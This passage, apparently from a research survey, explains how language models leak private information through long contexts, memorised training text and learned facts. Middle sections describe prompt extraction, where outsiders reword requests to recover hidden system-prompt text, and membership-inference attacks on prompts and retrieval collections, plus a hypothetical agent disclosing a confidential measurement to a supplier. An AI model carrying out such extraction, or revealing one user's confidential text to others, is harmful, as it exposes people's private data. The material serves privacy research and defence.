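Small models still have these problems, as the November 2026 scores in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) show. The best models have improved a great deal on at least one difficult test, OpenAI's eight-needle test. It hides several similar requests in a long conversation, and the model has to reproduce the reply to a particular one, such as the third poem on some subject. The table's figures for this test come from *GPT‑6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of a model released in September 2026.

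| Test | Model | Score with less text | Score with more text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa | GPT-4o (2024) | 99.3% below 1,000 tokens | 69.7% at 32,000 |
| NoLiMa | Qwen2.5-7B (small, open) | 36.7% at 4,000 tokens | 17.2% at 32,000 |
| NoLiMa | Qwen3-4B (small, open) | 30.6% at 4,000 tokens | 4.0% at 32,000 |
| Eight needles | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% at 256,000–512,000 tokens | 73.8% at 512,000–1 million |
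| Eight needles | GPT-6 Astra | 100% at 256,000–512,000 tokens | 96.3% at 512,000–1 million |

The programmer Simon Willison wrote in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI "may have vanquished" a long-standing problem. The scores support this for long contexts with many similar items. They are weaker evidence for questions that share no words with the fact, because the eight-needle question describes the request the model has to find.

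The kind of question also matters for small models. On a more ordinary question-answering task, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell only from 86.4% at 4,000 tokens to 71.4% at 64,000. The method in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation*, which adjusts how a model encodes token positions, raised the same model's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens from 17.2% to 29.1%.

A model can also retrieve a fact correctly when asked for it, yet fail to use it in another answer. *MWE-ECL* (2026) tests this with scenarios in which information early in a long text supports one answer and the usual meaning of the nearby words supports another. A separate question checks whether the model can report the early information. Sometimes it can, but it still answers the scenario according to the usual meaning. A chatbot that ignores a confidential fact in one reply may therefore state it in the next if somebody asks directly.

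### Who can get the fact out of a context

Attention has no built-in check on who is asking, so only the surrounding software can keep one person's text out of another person's replies.

Suppose the chemist's research group has an AI assistant in a shared channel, and she mentions the measurement there on Monday. On Tuesday, a visiting student asks the assistant what the group is working on. If Monday's messages are still in the context, or a memory feature has put them back, the reply may include the 212 kelvin figure.

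An agent can reveal a fact to someone who hasn't asked it anything. An agent that has read the chemist's draft might email a supplier for a quote on cooling equipment and explain that the equipment must reach 212 kelvin because brelanite loses its magnetism at that temperature. The explanation is relevant to the task, so the model is likely to write it.

Companies also put confidential text in a system prompt, the instructions that their software places before a user's first message. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (2024) describes prompt extraction, in which an outsider recovers hidden text by sending the model instructions through its normal interface. Telling the model to keep the prompt secret makes disclosure less likely, but the text is still in the context. A model that refuses one request may answer a reworded one or reveal part of the text in a summary.

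Hiding the fact in a long document does little to protect it. Judging by the eight-needle scores, the best models seem able to find a specific item among close to a million tokens, and someone who gets a wrong answer can rephrase the question and try again.

An outsider may also want to know only whether a particular text is in the context. If the clinic's prompt contains real patients' messages, confirming that one person's message is there reveals that this person is a patient. Researchers call this membership inference, as they do for texts in training data. *On the Privacy Risk of In-context Learning* (2024), an early study, tested it by putting examples from a small private dataset in the prompt without changing the model's weights. The simulated attacker could submit texts and see the probability of each possible answer. An example in the prompt tends to make the model more confident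 about the same text, and the attacker can look for that difference.

*Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* cites earlier comparisons in which examples in a prompt were easier to detect than examples used for fine-tuning or for two ways of adapting a model that take less compute. This fits how attention works, since a prompt may hold only a handful of examples and every prediction can draw on each of them directly.

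*Membership Inference Attacks for Retrieval Based In-Context Learning for Document Question Answering* (Kulkarni, Koskela and Zumot, 2026) studies a more realistic arrangement. A company's software searches a private collection for examples similar to each question and adds them to the prompt, and the attacker can only use the finished service from outside. The paper's two attacks submit the opening parts of a text and use the replies to estimate whether the whole text is in the collection. Only one of them needs a separate reference model to compare with the replies. Both can work even if the attacker has only a paraphrase of the text, and in many cases they did better than three earlier attacks while using few openings. Removing a document's exact wording therefore may not hide its presence in the collection.

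Kulkarni and colleagues also tested a defence called ensemble prompting, which substantially reduced the leakage from the attack that needs no reference model. Ensemble methods generally divide the private examples among several prompts, run the model on each and combine the answers, so that each example has less influence on the result. Suppose the clinic uses ten prompts with one patient's message in each. If one message raises the probability of a certain answer from 0.60 to 0.95 in its own prompt and has no effect on the others, the average rises by only 0.035, which is much harder for an outsider to notice.

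This suits the clinic, which wants the model to pick up a pattern common to all ten messages, but it would not suit the chemist, who needs the model to use one particular measurement. If only one of ten prompts contained her sentence, combining the model's answers would hide the 212 kelvin figure from her as well as from a stranger.

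## Whether text seen once in training can be recited later

Suppose a training text contains a nine-digit account number, and the model initially gives all ten digits the same probability at every position. After the words that lead up to it, the number has a probability of 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. Now suppose one exposure adds 0.5 to the log-probability of each digit. Each digit's probability rises from 0.1 to about 0.16, and the probability of the whole number grows by a factor of e^4.5, or about 90:

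10⁻⁹ × 90 = 9 × 10⁻⁸

A 90-fold rise may well be enough for recognition, but a stranger who typed the exact words before the number would still have to prompt the model about 11 million times, on average, to get the number once.

A few more exposures would change this completely if each added the same amount and nothing wore off in between:

| Exposures | Probability of each digit | Probability of the whole number |
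|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 1 in a billion |
| 1 | 0.16 | 1 in 11 million |
| 2 | 0.27 | 1 in 123,000 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1 in 1,400 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 1 in 15 |

Real training is less regular, but the table helps explain why models often recite repeated texts and rarely recite others.

The calculation assumes that the software draws each digit at random according to its probability. Most of the experiments below instead use greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. In this example, greedy decoding would reveal the number after one exposure, because the right digit's probability of 0.16 is higher than the roughly 0.09 left for each of the others. This holds only if the model had no earlier preference among the digits. If it already favoured a wrong digit at even one of the nine positions, that digit could remain the most probable, and the completion would be wrong.

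### Early experiments with few exposures

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020), Carlini, Tramer and colleagues got GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, to recite text that appeared in only one of its training documents. They generated 600,000 samples, examined 1,800 likely candidates and found memorised text in 604. Text that appeared in just one document included the usernames of six people in a chat log and random strings of up to 87 characters.

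A text can occur many times in one document, so a model that recites text found in only one document has not necessarily learned it from one exposure. The researchers listed nine random strings that each came from a single document, and each string occurred between 10 and 311 times in its document.

One document listed some web links more often than others, so the researchers used it to test the effect of repetition. They gave GPT-2 the opening that the links shared and sampled 10,000 continuations. The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every tested link that occurred 33 times or more and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. The smallest version, with 117 million parameters, produced no links at all. A measurement that a chemist repeats in the abstract, a table and the conclusion of a draft is therefore more likely to leak than one stated only once.

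Orhan controlled the number of exposures directly in 19 models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Most models passed the recognition test after one exposure, even though some of the controls differed from the studied sentence by a single word, such as "duty" in place of "obligation". To test recall, Orhan gave the models the first half of each sentence and used greedy decoding to generate the rest. The best models completed ordinary sentences very well after two exposures, and most models did so after three. Even the best models stayed near chance on random words and random strings after two exposures.

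Models recited a few sentences perfectly after one exposure. Orhan compared these sentences with the others in the 7-billion-parameter model and found that they were shorter on average, but had been no more predictable to the model beforehand. So a model can sometimes recite a sentence it has seen once, at least when a researcher has tuned its training for memorization.

These memories faded quickly. Orhan showed one 6-billion-parameter model the sentences three times and then trained it on news articles. Recall fell steeply within about ten updates and more slowly after that. The model could still recall some sentences almost perfectly after 100,000 updates, but its recall of random strings had dropped to chance after about ten. Recognition lasted much better than recall. Orhan did not test how long a memory lasts after a single exposure, but such a memory would presumably start weaker and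 fade sooner.

In *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, Howard and Whitaker (2023) describe noticing fast learning by accident while fine-tuning a model on three passes through the same multiple-choice science questions. The loss dropped suddenly each time the questions began to repeat, from 0.8 to 0.5 after the first pass and from 0.5 to under 0.2 after the second. They had expected it to fall gradually.

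They first suspected a bug in their training software. They also wondered whether the cause was LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights instead of the full model. But other developers had seen the same drops with their own software, and with full fine-tuning. The remaining explanation was that the model recognised each question after one exposure.

Howard and Whitaker tested this by starting the first pass with a low learning rate, raising it, and lowering it again towards the end. They kept the questions in the same order for the second pass. In that pass, the loss fell sharply on questions the model had first trained on at a high learning rate, and rose again on those from the end of the first pass, when the rate was low. A bug at the boundary between passes would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

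In Weights & Biases' *Can LLMs Learn from a Single Example?*, Whitaker reproduced the effect on Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta. The loss dropped suddenly when the model went through 5,000 examples three times, but not when it went through 15,000 different examples once. This is good evidence that seeing an example once in fine-tuning can make a model much better at predicting it. However, a lower loss shows recognition, and neither experiment tested whether the model could write a question out. On a multiple-choice test, a model can lower its loss just by remembering which answer was right.

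### The dispute over pretraining

A single text has much less influence in pretraining than in fine-tuning. Two research teams have reached opposite conclusions about single exposures in pretraining. Both used Pythia, a family of open models whose developers published many checkpoints and the training data in its original order.

Duan, Khona and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Latent Memories in Large Language Models*, followed texts through the training of Pythia-1B and a second open model, Amber-7B. They gave each checkpoint 32 tokens of a text, had it generate the next 64 by greedy decoding, and counted how many tokens they would have to insert, delete or replace to match the original. They kept only texts that a compression program could not shrink below 80% of their length, which excluded simple patterns such as number lists.

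The models did not recall the great majority of these texts. They recited a small number almost word for word, and the number of errors in these fluctuated around a steady average instead of increasing as training went on. The models stopped reciting some texts and then recited them again thousands of updates later, although by the researchers' count the models had not trained on those texts again.

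Duan and colleagues call this latent memorisation, and they tested whether the missing texts were still in the weights. They chose texts on which one checkpoint made more than 50 errors but a later one made fewer than 10. They added a little random noise to every weight of the earlier checkpoint, repeated this 200 times and kept the best completion for each text. These completions were about as accurate as the later checkpoint's. Noise did not recover texts that the model had never recited or had not yet trained on. Drawing 200 random completions at each of four settings did not reliably recover the latent texts either. The researchers concluded that the latent texts had been in the weights even when the model failed to recite them.

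Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, consider such cases an illusion. They sampled texts that Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter version could recite, and estimated how often each occurred in the training data. For 94% of them the answer was at least once in five million training sequences, which works out to about 20 times in the whole dataset. They read through the remaining 6% and found four kinds of text:

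- **Templates (54%).** The wording follows a standard form, and the prompt usually supplies the parts that vary. One example is program code that repeats a name from the prompt.
- **Variants (21%).** The text is common, but this copy has unusual spacing, punctuation or wording, so a search for exact matches misses the others. Examples include a Bible passage and a rule of evidence.
- **Continuing patterns (17%).** The text repeats itself or counts upwards.
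- **Combinations (8%).** The text joins common phrases in a way that the prompt makes clear, as in a list of drug names and their abbreviations.

In many of these cases, a checkpoint from before the text appeared in training could already write it, or something very close.

Huang and colleagues also tested this directly by taking a partly trained Pythia model, putting a new passage into one batch, and continuing training for 200 updates. At a batch size of 128, the longest stretch the 6.9-billion-parameter model could recite from a passage averaged about 12 tokens, compared with about 5 when the passage's tokens were shuffled. Larger batches led to shorter recited stretches of the unshuffled passages.

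Twelve tokens is as long as the chemist's sentence about brelanite, but this was the best result from many prompts for each passage, and it probably came from the part that was easiest to predict. The researchers also made memorisation easier than in Pythia's real training, with a learning rate about twice as high, shorter texts and batches an eighth of the size. But they averaged over only 16 passages, so the experiment can't rule out rare exceptions.

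How well Duan's result withstands this criticism depends largely on how the team looked for duplicates. They used datasets that others had already deduplicated, and repeated the analysis with their own filter, which counted a training text as a repeat if it shared an unbroken run of at least 30 tokens with the 64-token target. This filter catches a copy with one changed token, because one of the two remaining runs must be at least 32 tokens long, but it can miss a copy with two. If the 22nd and 43rd tokens differ, the matching runs are 21, 20 and 21 tokens long, so the filter treats a text that is 97% identical as a different one. The comparison also covered only the training period under study, so it may have missed earlier copies.

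The compression test does not solve this problem, because a compression program detects repetition only within a single text. A legal notice that appears on thousands of websites can still count as complex.

Both examples in Duan and colleagues' main table look like boilerplate. One is an automatic reply from a chat channel for users of the Ubuntu operating system, telling a Spanish speaker where to get help in Spanish. A bot like this sends much the same message to many people, and the prompt already contained this user's name. At two later checkpoints, the model added an instruction to type a "/join" command. That instruction is missing from the supposed original and most likely came from another version of the bot's message.

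The other example is a blogger's disclaimer advising readers to check product claims with the manufacturer. The model reproduced this standard advice at every checkpoint shown. It made errors when the text returned to the blog itself, and at one checkpoint it invented a statement about the Coca-Cola Company.

Familiar templates could also explain why a model stops reciting a text and later recites it again. If the model has learned several versions of a message, a small change in the weights, from training or random noise, may switch it from one version to another. The unseen texts in Duan's noise experiment do not rule this out. The researchers picked latent texts that the model had recited at some point, but they did not pick the unseen texts that way, so the unseen group probably contained few templates. A better control would be to test whether a checkpoint from just before each text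 appeared in training could already complete it.

Huang's explanation therefore fits the published examples better, though it may not cover every text in Duan's data. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a 2026 review of the field, agrees with Huang. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that people overrate the danger of models reciting pretraining text, especially text that appeared fewer than four times. They cite Carlini and colleagues in support, although that team had called extraction a practical threat.

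Duan's result still matters for anyone testing a model because, whatever causes the fluctuations, a model that fails to recite a text at one checkpoint may recite it at the next.

### Planting texts in a full training run

In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues avoided much of this difficulty by deciding at random which texts to repeat and how often. Templates and common phrases were therefore about equally likely to end up in every group. They trained Hubble models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. For each combination, they trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with planted material.

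The planted material included passages from books and Wikipedia, biographies, chat logs and test questions. According to the appendices of *Hubble* (2025), the book passages were 1,000 characters long, and the invented biographies gave details such as a birth date, a university, an email address and a random ID. Before planting the items, the researchers searched the web text for matches and removed 7,540 documents. They then inserted each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, using only some of these counts for smaller datasets. All the copies together made up 0.08% of the smaller training set and 0.016% of the larger one.

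The researchers then tested whether four standard methods could tell planted book passages from similar passages they had left out. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random planted passage above a random unplanted one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. The results below are for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens, using passages from little-read books.

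| Copies in the training data | Scores of the four methods |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.53–0.55 |
| 4 | 0.55–0.62 |
| 16 | 0.72–0.81 |
| 64 | 0.99–1.00 |
| 256 | 0.95–1.00 |

After one exposure, the methods did barely better than guessing. Reciting a passage is harder than recognising it, so this model is very unlikely to recite a typical passage it saw once. Wei and colleagues also found that measuring the loss on book passages detected memorisation at fewer copies than testing for exact recitation did.

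One exposure had a measurable effect on some of the test questions. The score on those questions depends on which of a few answers the model assigns the highest probability, so a small rise in one answer's probability can change the result. A secret with only a few possible values, such as whether a drug trial succeeded, may leak in the same way. A small rise is less likely to expose a nine-digit number, which has a billion possible values.

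In the biographies, the risk grew quickly with repetition. With 16 copies, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens filled in missing personal details with close to 100% accuracy when the researchers gave it the most surrounding information. Some details, including occupations, email addresses and random IDs, followed a different pattern.

Models trained on 500 billion tokens remembered less than models trained on 100 billion, even though both saw the same number of copies of the text. Wei and colleagues call this dilution. Both used the same batch size, so each copy made up the same share of one update. The larger training set added about 190,000 other updates, which gave the model more chances to forget the text. The 8-billion-parameter model remembered more than the 1-billion-parameter model from the same number of copies.

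These two effects may offset each other in a commercial chatbot. Its model may have far more parameters than Hubble's, but its training set may also be 30 times as large as Hubble's larger training set. Hubble therefore shows the direction of each effect but not their net result for such a model.

### How later training wears a memory away

Wei and colleagues also trained six smaller models, with 1 billion parameters each, to test whether the timing of an exposure matters. Each model received the planted texts during only one half or one quarter of its training. The model that received them only in the first quarter had not retained them by the end of training, while the one that received them only in the last quarter retained more than a model that had received them throughout.

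After a short warm-up, the learning rate fell steadily to a tenth of its peak, so the late texts generally changed the weights less than the early ones did. The model still recalled the late texts better, presumably because less training followed them.

An older study, *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), found no such effect. It found about as many memorised texts early in the training order as late, and concluded that developers could not protect a text by moving it to the beginning or end. Repetition may explain the difference. Most texts that Pythia models can recite occur many times, so the position of any one copy is a poor guide to when the model last trained on the text. *Hubble* kept all the copies of a text within one period, which is closer to what happens with a text that occurs once.

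Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, examined why later training erases some texts and spares others. They split the effect of an update on a text's loss into three factors:

change in loss = −(sensitivity × size of the update × alignment)

Sensitivity measures how strongly the loss on this text reacts to changes in the weights. Alignment is positive if the update moves the weights in a direction that helps with the text, negative if the direction does harm, and zero if it makes no difference. If a text's own update has an alignment of 0.25 and every later update has an alignment of −0.01, 25 later updates cancel the gain, provided the other factors stay the same. If the later updates have an alignment of zero, the gain lasts.

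The researchers applied this to texts that Pythia models could recite, comparing those that occurred more than five times in the training data with those that occurred up to five times. They used texts the models could not recite as controls. In Pythia-1B, the alignment of a text with its own update averaged 0.3 to 0.4 for the frequent texts, about 0.25 for the rare ones and about 0.18 for the controls. Other training data worked against the frequent texts, so the model needed repeated exposures to keep them. For the rare texts, the alignment with other data was close to zero.

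This could explain how a model retains a rare text through a long training run. If hardly any other text changes the same combination of weights, a small gain from seeing the rare text can last. But low interference is not enough for the model to recite a text, because the controls also had little interference and were not recited.

The study is weaker evidence about single exposures because its rare texts could occur up to five times. The researchers also had to simulate the updates by adding each text to a batch at the available checkpoints, and they studied only 32 texts of each kind.

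One of their results even suggests that many of the rare texts were easy to predict from the start. The loss on the rare texts fell below the loss on the controls within the first 1% of training. If a text has five copies scattered at random over the training data, the chance that any of them falls in the first 1% is less than 5%, so most of the rare texts had probably not appeared yet when the gap opened. Eichin and colleagues describe the gap as early memorisation, but Huang's explanation in terms of templates and common phrases seems to fit at least as well.

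### Why fine-tuning carries more risk

Dilution protects text much less in fine-tuning than in pretraining. In Hubble's pretraining, each sequence was one of 1,024 in its batch, and in the longer runs an average of about 119,000 updates followed it. In Whitaker's fine-tuning experiment, each example was one of eight in its batch, and a pass over 5,000 examples took 625 updates. An example near the end of such a run makes up a large share of its update and has very little training after it.

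In *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorization for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025), Slack and Al Moubayed measured verbatim recall during fine-tuning in models with 1.4 billion to 70 billion parameters. They made up to eight passes through up to 5,000 examples, so a model could train on a text eight times even if it occurred only once in the data. After each pass, they gave the model 12 to 20 tokens from an example and checked whether it wrote the next 20 exactly.

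The number of examples the models could recite rose sharply during the first few passes, often well before the models reached their best performance on new text. Developers commonly stop training at that best point, by which time the model may already recite private examples. Larger models generally memorised more.

Models usually memorised an example gradually, over several passes. Before a model could recite an example exactly, it tended to reproduce more runs of four to six tokens from that example than from examples it never memorised. This fits the nine-digit calculation, in which most of the effect of the early exposures comes before any result is visible.

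### What makes one exposure stick

The type of text also matters. Huang and colleagues found that, in most cases, models memorised ordinary passages better than shuffled ones. They also found that only some of the tokens in a recited passage depended on the memory of its opening, and that the model filled in the rest by ordinary prediction.

This gives the chemist some protection, because a model could reproduce every ordinary word of her sentence and still get the number wrong. Duan's method would count that as a single error, but her secret would not have leaked.

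Developers can also strengthen memorisation without intending to expose training text. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) changed the loss to push models harder towards confident predictions. As the push grew stronger, the models assigned higher probability to texts that occurred only once, although rare texts remained harder to recall than frequent ones.

The table lists the main conditions that make a model more likely to recite text it saw once. Several of the experiments behind it showed the model the text more than once, so they are better evidence that a condition raises the likelihood than of how much it does.

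| Condition | Evidence | Did the test use one exposure? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | Hubble's 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies than the 1-billion-parameter one (Wei and colleagues) | Partly; the numbers of copies ranged from 1 to 256 |
| Smaller training set | The same number of copies left a stronger memory in 100 billion tokens than in 500 billion (Wei and colleagues) | Partly; the numbers of copies ranged from 1 to 256 |
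| Higher learning rate | On the second pass, the loss fell most for questions first seen at a high rate (Howard and Whitaker) | Yes, but it measured recognition in fine-tuning |
| Smaller batch | Models recited longer stretches of a new passage (Huang and colleagues) | Yes |
| Late position in training | Texts from the last quarter lasted, and texts from the first quarter did not (Wei and colleagues) | Partly; many texts had several copies |
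| Predictable wording | A model recited about 12 tokens of ordinary passages and 5 of shuffled ones (Huang and colleagues) | Yes |
| Repetition within the document | GPT-2 produced links that occurred 33 times or more in one document, but none that occurred 17 times or fewer (Carlini and colleagues) | No; one document contained many exposures |

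## Whether a fact or idea seen once in training can be used later

A model that cannot recite a text may still use its content. Suppose a mathematician's draft explains the central idea of her proof in a passage of 1,000 tokens, and training raises the probability of every token to 0.99. The chance of an exact recitation is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. But suppose the idea is to use a method that nobody has tried on the problem, and it is one of 50 plausible methods. A competitor then only needs the model to suggest that method ahead of the other 49, in any words.

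The reverse also happens. In Jang, Kim and Lee's experiment with invented capitals, a model could complete its training sentences but could not produce the same facts in another form.

### What one exposure does to an invented fact

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, tested wording and content separately. They used OLMo, a family of open models whose developers published intermediate checkpoints and the training data in its original order. GPT-4 wrote 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as a fortieth government of Mars. The researchers then resumed OLMo's pretraining and slipped the passages into its ordinary batches:

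- 40 passages appeared once.
- 40 appeared ten times in identical wording, 100 updates apart.
- 40 appeared ten times, 100 updates apart, with new wording each time.

After each update, the researchers measured the log-probability of the last few words of test sentences. Each passage had 15 test sentences, five of each of three kinds. Wording probes copied a sentence from the passage. Meaning probes paraphrased that sentence but kept its ending. Combination probes were new sentences whose endings a reader could work out only by combining several parts of the passage.

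The log-probability jumped on all three kinds of probe soon after the model trained on a passage, and then declined. The jump was largest for wording, smaller for meaning and smallest for combination. The first exposure to a passage produced a larger jump than later ones. So a single exposure raises the probability a model gives to the content of a text as well as its wording.

The 7-billion-parameter model gained more from each exposure than the 1-billion-parameter one, but a checkpoint already trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more than one trained on about 170 billion.

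To measure forgetting, Chang and colleagues calculated what share of the gain remained after the peak. For identical copies and wording probes, in the model that had trained on 500 billion tokens, the share fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of time:

share remaining ≈ constant − 0.25 × log₁₀(updates since the peak)

Each tenfold increase in the number of updates therefore erased another quarter of the gain. The researchers extrapolated that the whole gain would disappear after about 100 billion tokens, or 25,000 updates. The latest checkpoint lost its gain more slowly because its learning rate was lower, and they estimated that its gain would disappear after about 390 billion tokens.

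Chang and colleagues suggest that the gains from seeing a fact add up only if the fact comes up again before the last gain wears off. They call the longest gap that still allows learning the learnability threshold. A training run of 15 trillion tokens contains 150 stretches of 100 billion, so a fact that occurs once near the beginning would be forgotten well before the end. But this is a long extrapolation, because the researchers followed the models for only about 1,500 updates after the last exposure. They also fitted the line to passages that the model had seen ten times, and a fact seen once may fade differently, especially if little other text disturbs the same weights.

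Identical copies produced larger jumps than reworded copies but faster forgetting, and the two groups ended with similar gains. With reworded copies, the gap between the wording and meaning probes almost disappeared. A mathematician who pastes successive rewrites of her paper into a chatbot is therefore giving the model good material for learning its content.

Chang and colleagues never asked the models to write an answer, so the jump after one exposure may have been too small to change what a model would write.

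### How often a fact has to occur

Later studies have counted how often facts occur in a model's training data and tested which ones the model can use. In *From Data to Knowledge*, Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025) trained eight models with 172 million to 432 million parameters on Wikipedia. They counted a fact each time one sentence named both of the things it connects, such as the Boeing 747 and its manufacturer. To test a fact, they wrote one statement for each possible answer and checked whether the model gave the true statement the highest probability. They then fitted a curve to the results:

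chance of a right answer = 1 − 0.88 / (1 + occurrences)^α

The exponent α describes how much a model gains from additional occurrences. It ranged from 0.084 for the weakest model to 0.120 for the strongest. The table shows the curve's values for those two models.

| Occurrences in the training data | Weakest model | Strongest model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 1 | 17% | 19% |
| 10 | 28% | 34% |
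| 100 | 40% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 51% | 62% |

On this curve, the first occurrence adds five to seven percentage points. This probably doesn't accurately measure the effect of one exposure, because the count misses facts that Wikipedia spreads over two sentences or implies without naming both things. Models can also guess, which helps explain the 12% at zero occurrences. Choosing the best statement from a list is also easier than producing an answer unaided.

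Other studies also found that frequency matters a great deal. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that OLMo's chance of answering correctly rose steadily with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, and that this pattern appeared early in training. *LMEnt* (2025) counted frequency more accurately, using mentions of the people and things involved instead of matching strings. It tracked facts that a 1-billion-parameter model learned and later forgot, and found that learning did not follow the rise and fall of the learning rate.

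Larger models seem to need to see a fact fewer times to learn it. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (2025) looked for the level of popularity above which a model answers 60% of questions correctly. In three families of open models, this level generally fell as model size increased. The study used Wikipedia page views as a stand-in for frequency, so it does not show how many occurrences a leading model would need.

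A falling loss can be a poor guide to whether a model has learned to use a fact. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the same documents 100 times. The model's predictions of the documents improved and then levelled off, but its ability to answer questions about the facts in them peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed. In the study's other experiments, models learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned subjects, and any gains soon faded.

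### Facts that a model stores but does not produce

A wrong answer may mean that the model never stored the fact, or that it stored the fact but didn't recall it when asked. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to distinguish these cases by testing 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

The researchers counted a fact as encoded if a model could usually supply it after reading the original article up to where the fact appears. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer four ordinary questions about it. Two asked for the fact in the same direction as the article, and two reversed it. For example, a model might have to name the club where the band Oasis played its first show, and then name the band that played its first show at that club.

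The leading models encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11% or 12% when they could reason first.

Rare facts were much harder to recall than to encode. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the rare facts it had encoded and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning raised recall by 20 percentage points for the rare facts and 11 for the popular ones.

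These results do not show that leading models store facts they have seen once. Calderon and colleagues measured rarity by page views, and a page that few people visit may still have many copies on other websites. The encoding test also supplied a long passage, typically about 100 words, which may have helped a model infer some answers.

The results make a model's failure to answer a question weaker evidence that it lacks the fact. If a chemist asks a chatbot about brelanite and gets no useful answer, her measurement is not necessarily safe, because she may have asked in the wrong way or turned reasoning off. Multiple-choice questions can also reveal knowledge that open ones miss. Most of the models did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but not when they could choose it from a list. A rival who had already narrowed the temperature down to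 four values could ask the model to choose among them.

In Google's Gemma 3 family, the model with 1 billion parameters failed to encode 85% of facts, while the model with 27 billion failed to encode 23%. Experiments on small models may therefore understate how much a leading model retains.

### How later training can make a memorised fact usable

A model may store a fact in an unusable form, then become able to use it after training on something else. Wu, Das and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They invented pairs of names, such as a person and that person's mother, and joined each pair with a meaningless token. They trained a model on the pairs until it could supply the second name when given the first name and the token. The model could not tell from these texts how the two names were related.

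The researchers then briefly fine-tuned the model on ordinary questions about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?" One pass over a single form of question, covering 50 of the 100 pairs for each kind of relationship, raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 36% to 76%. The model could answer questions about pairs not covered in this fine-tuning, even in new wordings and in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese.

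This worked better when the model had memorised the pairs more firmly. In one test with books and their authors, a model trained on the pairs three times could complete 48% of them. After the same kind of fine-tuning, it answered 35% of newly worded questions. With six passes, the model memorised every pair and then answered 89% of the questions.

A developer could therefore make a secret easier to extract without training on it again. If a model is trained on a chat, later training on answering questions may help it use the facts in that chat. A test of the earlier checkpoint would not detect this change. But Wu and colleagues gave their models at least three passes over a small set of facts, and a single exposure in pretraining would leave much less information in the model for later training to make usable.

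### Attempts to store conversations in the weights

Some researchers have tried to make models remember what users tell them by training the models on it. Their results suggest how much repetition this takes.

In *On the Way to LLM Personalization*, Magister, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) had Llama 3 8B write questions and answers about each of 100 short conversations. They then trained a small set of weights added to the model on those questions and answers. After ten passes, the best version correctly answered 81.5% of yes-or-no questions about whether a conversation had covered something. A system that looked up stored text scored 83.5%.

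After one pass, accuracy was only 56% to 58%, where guessing would give 50%. One pass contained far more than one exposure, since each conversation had about 35 questions and answers. The researchers also multiplied the loss on these by ten to give them more weight in training. But they finished training on each conversation before starting the next, so later conversations could overwrite what the model had learned from earlier ones.

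*Some Memories Must Fade* (Vijayvargiya and Lokesh, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that stores each statement in a separate combination of added weights, to reduce interference between statements, and lets old memories fade on a schedule. For each statement worth keeping, a small controller chooses between 20 and 150 training steps. Five rounds of 20 steps worked about as well as a single round of 100. The reading component learned to answer "Unknown" 90% of the time for statements trained for only 20 steps, because answers based on such weak memories are often wrong.

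A developer might avoid the repetition by changing the weights without gradient descent. *Self-Keyed In-Parameter Memorization for External Memory-Free Dialogue Recall in Frozen Language Models* (2026) proposes a formula that writes each of a user's messages directly into one layer of the network. If providers adopted such a method, one message could have a lasting effect on the weights by design. The danger to the user would then depend on whether the provider kept separate altered weights for each person.

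### How a surprising text can spill into other answers

A new fact can also turn up in answers where it doesn't belong. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. Each text contained one of 12 keywords, and many were deliberately strange. One ended by associating joy with the colour vermilion. After training on it, the model sometimes described sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion too.

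The researchers call this priming. They measured it on prompts that had the same theme as the keyword but no logical connection with the text:

priming score = average of (keyword's probability after training / probability before training)

If training on the text raised the probability of "vermilion" after "The color of sand is" from one in 100,000 to one in 1,000, that prompt would contribute a ratio of 100.

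Sun and colleagues compared several properties of the texts and found that the best predictor of priming was the probability the model gave the keyword in its original sentence before training. Texts usually caused priming if this probability was below about one in 1,000, and caused very little if it was higher. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The researchers also rewrote some of the texts that caused the most priming so that they led up to the surprising word more gradually. This reduced the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, which supports the idea that surprise is a cause of priming.

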